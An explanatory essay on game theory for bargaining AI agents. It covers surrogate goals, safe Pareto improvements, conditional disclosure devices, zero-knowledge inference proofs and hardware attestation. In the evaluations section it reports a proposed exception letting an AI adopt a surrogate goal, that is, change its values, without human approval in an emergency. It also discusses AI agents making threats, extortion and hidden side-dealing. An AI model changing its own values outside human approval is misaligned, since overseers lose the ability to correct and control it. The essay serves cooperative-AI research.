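A threatener will use the surrogate only if it believes that the agent will respond to it. Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent will ignore a threat to burn money. It then expects to be paid 66.5% of the time instead of 70%. The surrogate threat is worth at least the 3.6 it expects from a real threat only if it would lose no more than about 1.16 by carrying the surrogate threat out. If the chance of being ignored is 10%, the limit is about 0.49. If the chance is more than one in seven, the threatener prefers to threaten real harm even if it would lose nothing by carrying out the surrogate threat.

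The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests this kind of discount to compensate threateners for the risk of targeting the surrogate. But in the earlier figures, a large discount attracts new threats, so it is better to reduce their doubt about the surrogate. A readable decision procedure helps the target do this, because a threatener who can run a copy of the agent can check that it responds to both kinds of threat the same way.

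Some threateners will ignore the surrogate because they don't know about it or can't adapt. If the agent still gives in to real threats 70% of the time, these threateners leave the principal no worse off than before. If 30% of threateners ignore the surrogate, the average loss is 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 7.2 = 5.1, compared with 7.2 without the surrogate.

The designer could get more threateners to target the surrogate by having the agent refuse all real threats. If the same 30% still ignored the surrogate, the average loss would rise to 0.7 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.94. The stricter policy lowers the average loss only if it reduces the share who ignore the surrogate to below about 16%.

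### Kovařík's objection

Kovařík argues that surrogate goals work as intended only if everyone keeps bargaining as if surrogate goals didn't exist. Once some threats are harmless, principals have less reason to let their agents pay. In the running example, a principal always loses 6 if its agent pays. If its agent refuses, the principal loses 10 when the threatener does real harm and nothing when the threatener burns money. If more than 40% of threateners use the surrogate, the principal does better by telling its agent always to refuse.

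Threateners who expect principals to order their agents to refuse will go back to threatening real harm. If they do so when principals are already giving that order, the result is the harm that the surrogate goal was supposed to prevent.

Nobody has to plan this change. If companies keep the agents that lost the least money last year, their agents will become less willing to give in as harmless threats become more common.

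One reply is that the agent should commit to responding as it would have if surrogate goals had never existed. A commitment only to respond the same way to both kinds of threat is not enough, since an agent that refuses both also meets that condition. Kovařík accepts that the stronger commitment would solve the problem but doubts that people could make it. If surrogate goals were common, it would be hard to say how a company would have trained its agents without them.

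Oesterheld agrees that it would be a problem if someone spent 20 years making decisions about AI training knowing that a surrogate goal would protect them. But he thinks the condition is realistic for an isolated dispute. Two parties could send lawyers to negotiate under contracts that tie the lawyers' pay to the payoffs in the modified game. The lawyers would know that burning money doesn't hurt their clients, but it would still reduce their own pay, so they would bargain as usual. A client might still hire a more aggressive lawyer than it otherwise would.

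### Agreeing on an improvement

A surrogate goal requires only one side to change its agent, while other safe Pareto improvements require both sides to take part. For example, two parties who would otherwise fight over territory could settle the matter by lottery, with each side's chance equal to its chance of winning the war.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that renegotiate when their original strategies would lead to a bad outcome. In their example, two AI assistants have to choose one of three times for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, nobody meets and both principals get 0. A renegotiating program works like this:

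1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both programs followed their original strategies.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it carries out its part. Otherwise it goes ahead with its original strategy.

If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite slot, both principals get 0, but if both programs propose slot 3 instead, both principals get 1.

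The programs may also propose different improvements. If the first would resolve every clash with slot 1 and the second with slot 2, they still conflict. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve this by having each program accept at least the Pareto meet minimum, the outcome that gives every player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting another. Slots 1 and 2 are efficient here, and the lowest payoff for each principal is 1, so the programs can fall back on slot 3.

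Neither side does worse with this fallback than by conceding completely. The fallback also doesn't reward stubbornness, because an assistant that refuses to compromise gets 1 from it, compared with 3 if the other side had conceded.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that players always weakly prefer programs that guarantee them this minimum, meaning that they never expect to do worse by using one. The proof relies on several assumptions:

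- The players submit their programs at the same time and independently.
- Each can read exactly how the other's program would respond to any program it might have faced.
- Each is certain that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

The last assumption seems reasonable if players look closely at each other's programs. An opponent that bargained harder against renegotiators could lose its own access to the fallback. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an agent might use a cruder rule, such as demanding more from anyone who renegotiates at all. It also found a flaw in one of the 2024 programs, which offers the fallback even to opponents who have become more aggressive. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but the Center has not formally confirmed it.

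### Whether the safeguard encourages larger demands

Making conflict less harmful can make agents more willing to risk it. In the earlier game, two agents divided 100. Each could either wait or lock in a demand for 60, and they got nothing if both locked in. Each locked in 20% of the time and received 48 on average.

Now suppose a safeguard gives each agent 40 when both lock in. If each still locks in 20% of the time, each averages 49.6. But locking in is no longer risky. If the other agent waits, locking in brings 60 instead of 50, and if the other agent locks in, locking in and waiting both bring 40. If both agents therefore always lock in, each gets 40, which is less than they averaged without the safeguard.

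The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might prevent this. An agent satisfies participation independence if it makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the improvement. The other side can then join without making its opponent tougher. For example, if both agents have locked in, joining gets each 40 instead of nothing.

This doesn't rule out the bad result in the example. An agent that always locks in because it expects the other to have joined will also lock in when the other hasn't, so it satisfies participation independence. It fails a stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, which requires its demands to be the same as if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. With that knowledge, it would have locked in only 20% of the time. The Center hasn't settled whether agents need to meet the stricter condition before others will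 join.

If they do, the order in which a developer builds the agent matters. An agent that already has its surrogate goal when it chooses its bargaining policy counts a carried-out threat against that goal as a real loss, so it has a reason to be careful. If the developer fixes the policy first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later make conflict harmless, the developer has no reason to avoid an aggressive one. The developer should therefore install the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments.

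### Evaluations of current models

An AI system could also make a safe Pareto improvement impossible by committing too early, as in the races to lock in demands. Developers could accidentally prevent one too. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of a rule forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. The rule guards against misaligned AI, but it would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it couldn't reach anyone. The Center suggests a narrow exception for that case.

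Besides the tests for rash commitments mentioned earlier, the Center's April 2026 plans include tests of whether language models:

- suggest a safe Pareto improvement when one would clearly help
- can tell whether a given proposal is one
- reject good proposals because they misunderstand the other side's incentives
- are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute

The tests would begin with ordinary conversations, then move to negotiations between agents that hand tasks to other agents. A follow-up guide, *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), describes how to start this work and what should count as a clear failure.

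So far the Center has reported only an informal finding that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given plenty of background material. It thinks clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes negotiations, and is unsure how much it can learn about later models by studying today's. It also warns that training models to avoid these failures could backfire, for example by making them delay commitments that would have helped both sides.

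## Disclosing only what cooperation needs

A surrogate goal works only if threateners can see it, and a policy of refusing threats deters only those who know about it. But making the whole agent readable to show one helpful feature may also reveal weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. The designer therefore has to decide which parts of the agent to reveal, and to whom.

### Inspectors and a weak point

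*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and Country 2 accepts it or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is strong or weak, or which of two places is Country 2's weak point. Inspectors could measure the army's strength, but they would also find the weak point.

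Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each side. Country 2 would win 60% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, and Country 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that Country 2 is strong. If Country 1 made a surprise attack on the weak point, it would gain 20 and Country 2 would lose 30. If it attacked the wrong place, it would lose 30, so it won't attack if it has to guess where the weak point is.

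War is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to a strong Country 2 and 30 − 10 = 20 to a weak one. If Country 1 offers 50, Country 2 accepts either way and Country 1 keeps 50. If Country 1 offers 20, a weak Country 2 accepts and a strong one fights, which gives Country 1 an average of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60. Country 1 therefore offers 20, and war follows if Country 2 is strong. A formula in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) implies that Country 1 makes the lower offer whenever it puts the chance of a strong army below 60%.

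A strong Country 2 could avoid the war by admitting inspectors, but it would do worse:

| What happens | Country 1 gets | Strong Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection, an offer of 20, then war | 30 | 50 |
| Full inspection, an offer of 50, then a surprise attack | 70 | 20 |
| Inspectors learn only the army's strength, then an offer of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Full inspection on condition that Country 1 offers 60 and doesn't attack | 40 | 60 |

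If inspectors could measure a country's strength without finding its weak point, a strong country would lose nothing by admitting them, and a country that refused would reveal that it was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect AI systems to face the harder case, where proving one fact exposes others. Proving one thing about a neural network without cleanly separated parts may require revealing all of its parameters.

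### Disclosing on condition

In their remedy, each side submits a device that fixes what that side will disclose and do, depending on the other side's device. The devices follow a shared plan. In this example, the plan gives 60 to Country 2 if it is strong and 20 if it is weak, and forbids the surprise attack.

1. Both countries submit their devices at the same time.
2. Each device checks whether the other is the one that the plan calls for.
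3. If it is, the device discloses its country's private information in a form that the other side can verify.
4. Each device then carries out its part of the plan, which can depend on what both have disclosed.
5. If the check in step 2 fails, the device discloses nothing to the other side and punishes it as harshly as possible.

Country 1 expects 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 80 = 64 from this plan, compared with 60 before. If it submits some other device, Country 2 discloses nothing and fights regardless of the offer, which leaves Country 1 with 48 on average. A strong Country 2 gets 60 instead of 50, and a weak one still gets 20.

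The disclosure has to be verifiable because a weak Country 2 would otherwise pretend to be strong to collect 60. An earlier theorem by Forges (2013) did not include verified disclosure, so it had to exclude plans that reward such lies.

Under DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem, the devices can support a set of payoffs in equilibrium exactly when the payoffs are feasible and individually rational given each player's private information. Payoffs are feasible if some joint plan, possibly a random one, produces them on average. They are individually rational if each player, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it and kept their own information secret.

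This theorem, like Tennenholtz's, allows extortion. Country 1's device could punish Country 2 by offering nothing and attacking one of the two places at random. Country 1 would then lose 5 on average, and a strong Country 2 would get 50 − 15 = 35. A plan that gives a strong Country 2 only 40 is therefore also an equilibrium, even though that country would get 50 if nobody had devices.

DiGiovanni and Clifton contrast their devices with those of Peters and Szentes (2012), which also punish players who don't disclose but reveal their own information to everyone. With those devices, Country 1 in the example could submit a device that attacks the weak point once it is revealed. Country 2 would still punish Country 1 by fighting, but Country 1 would expect 48 + 20 = 68. That is more than the 64 it gets from the plan, so the plan would no longer be an equilibrium.

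### Programs that check each other without end

The devices in the theorem recognise only the exact devices in the plan, much as CliqueBot recognises only its own text. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that judges other programs by what they do. It discloses information and follows the plan if the others would do the same. It checks this by running the other programs, which run it in turn, and so on.

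The solution extends the simulating program described earlier, which sometimes cooperates without simulating the other program. At each level of simulation, all the programs read the same random number. With a small probability ε, this number makes them disclose and cooperate without the usual checks. The number must be shared because the simulations multiply at every level, and separate random numbers might never stop them all. The programs can't detect which level they are on, so they can't behave differently in a simulation.

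The process is certain to stop once two levels in a row draw this instruction. If ε is 5%, that takes 1/ε + 1/ε² = 420 levels on average, so the programs would have to store and reuse their results to finish in a reasonable time.

The shortcut also makes the program slightly exploitable. A cheater can gain at most (1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1 times the highest payoff available to any player, which is 10.8% of that payoff when ε is 5%. Lowering ε to 1% reduces the limit to 2.0% but raises the average number of levels to 10,100.

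The other side may also find private information in the code before any program has agreed to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed box that lets out only the devices' decisions and deletes its contents if a copy tries to send anything more. In 2023, they thought no existing AI system was transparent enough for this. They also warned that independently trained networks might not understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

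### Proving a single property

It may be enough to prove one fact and hide the rest. If Country 1 could prove that it never attacks first, Country 2 could admit inspectors without further conditions. Country 1 would then offer 50 and avoid the war without having to reveal the most it would have conceded.

Keeping a concession threshold secret prevents some honest deals. Suppose a seller can supply a part at no cost, and the part is worth anything from 0 to 10 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. A seller who can't see the value earns the most on average by charging 5. Half of the possible sales then fail, which eliminates a quarter of the total benefit. If the seller could read the value, every sale would go through, but the seller would charge the full value and the buyer would gain nothing. With the value hidden, the buyer gains 1.25 on average.

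Secrecy also protects an agent less if others can cheaply prove that they refuse threats, because the agents that stay silent then stand out as likely payers. (Opponents may also work out a hidden threshold from an agent's behaviour.)

A designer can rarely prove that a large neural network will never attack first, whatever its input. But the designer could put the network inside a public wrapper program, like the one described earlier, that blocks any attack unless the other side has already attacked. The proof only has to cover the wrapper, and the threshold stays inside the network. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) discusses a similar proof of one promise, that an AI provider does not keep its customers' data. The other side still needs evidence that the wrapper is running and that every action passes through it.

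### Proving which model replied

Cryptography can provide some of that evidence. A provider publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, then attaches to each reply a short proof that those weights produced it. The proof is "zero-knowledge" if it reveals nothing about the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system of this kind that the company released in November 2026.

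Such proofs were recently far too slow for large models. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the cost at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and proposed a cheaper method based on sampling. The newest systems are much faster:

| System | Model | Speed on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, November 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 110 tokens per second |
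| Attestable, August 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |

The figure for FlashProve comes from *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times. At that rate, a negotiation that needs 10 cents of computing would cost about $7 to $9.50 with proofs. A company might accept this for a $50,000 contract but not for a $20 meal.

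noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* gives the figures for Attestable, a start-up. Checking one of its proofs takes between 0.16 and 0.65 seconds. The system handles at most 16,000 tokens of context, a sixteenth of what the model itself can take, and it rounds some of the model's calculations to whole numbers. When noze reviewed the system in August, outsiders had no way to rerun its tests.

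### Attested execution

Hardware attestation costs far less. Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* how it works for a hosted model. The user's prompt is sent encrypted to a protected machine, where only the code running inside can read it. The hardware signs a certificate identifying that code, and an auditor compares the certificate with fingerprints of the public source code. The certificates are kept in public logs, so the auditor can also check later what ran on a given day. Several smaller providers already offer this, and OpenAI said in November that it was testing it.

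*Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) combines attested H100 chips with spot checks by zero-knowledge proof. In simulations, the system ran at 99% of the speed of an ordinary service and added $0.07 to the cost of each query. Spot checks deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If a verifier checks one reply in 50, the penalty must exceed 49 times what the cheater gains from a false reply that goes unchecked.

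Attestation requires trust in the hardware and in whoever has physical access to it. noze points out that NVIDIA's protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks. A target should therefore be wary of a certificate from a machine in the threatener's own building, and both sides may prefer a machine that neither controls.

Attested hardware doesn't guarantee that a service is trustworthy, either. Miller describes how the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to providers, then disconnected three of them, apparently including one that runs only attested hardware. Providers of that kind handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, but three disconnections are too few to show whether they are riskier than others.

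### What the proofs leave out

A proof that certain weights produced a reply doesn't show that the model is safe, that its prompt was honest, or that its owner will act on the reply. The owner might also run the model repeatedly and show only the reply it likes. Suppose an agent should give in to a threat 24% of the time. If its owner wants to pay and can run it ten times, the probability that at least one run gives in is 1 − 0.76<sup>10</sup>, or about 94%. To prevent this, the proof must also fix the random numbers the model uses.

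A proof about one agent also cannot show that its owner runs no other agent. Country 1 might run a proven agent that never attacks, and pass what it learns to a second agent that does. If the probability of this is *r*, which no proof about the first agent can lower, a strong Country 2 expects 60 − 30*r* from the plan and 50 from refusing inspection, so it should disclose only if *r* is below a third.

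Side agreements are just as hard to rule out. A third country could secretly offer Country 1 money for the location of the weak point, and Country 1's code would look the same. Country 1 can show its inspectors the contracts it has signed, but it can't prove there are no others.

A deposit can make up for some of this. If Country 1 forfeits more than 20 whenever any copy, or anyone else acting for it, attacks the weak point, it no longer gains from the attack. The deposit would have to be larger if an outsider might also pay for the attack, and it works only if Country 2 can show who was responsible. The designer can also guard against extra copies by giving the proven program the only key to an account, so that no other copy can spend the money.

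A proof also has to cover the behaviour that matters to the other side. If it leaves an agent free to cheat in the deal at hand, it cannot support cooperation in that deal, by Duclaux and colleagues' theorem on changes that an opponent can't detect. Duclaux and colleagues also found that a small loss of transparency could end cooperation altogether, so a designer should test how counterparts respond before hiding more.

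| Part of the agent | What to do with it | Cooperation this costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rule never to attack first | Reveal it to everyone | None; hiding it could lead to the war above, which wastes 20 |
| Policy of refusing threats | Reveal it before others can commit | Honest deals whose terms look like threats |
| Concession threshold | Hide it | A quarter of the possible benefit in the seller's example |
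| Weak points | Reveal them only to counterparts whose devices disclose and follow the plan | Deals that need this information, if the counterpart has no suitable device |
| Probability of giving in to a doubtful demand | Reveal it | Honest deals that a random refusal ends |
| Random draw | Hide it until the demand arrives | Deals in which the other side must see the draw before it can trust the agent |
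| Model weights | Hide them, and prove which model replied | Deals too small to cover the cost of proof, or that need a guarantee for every input |
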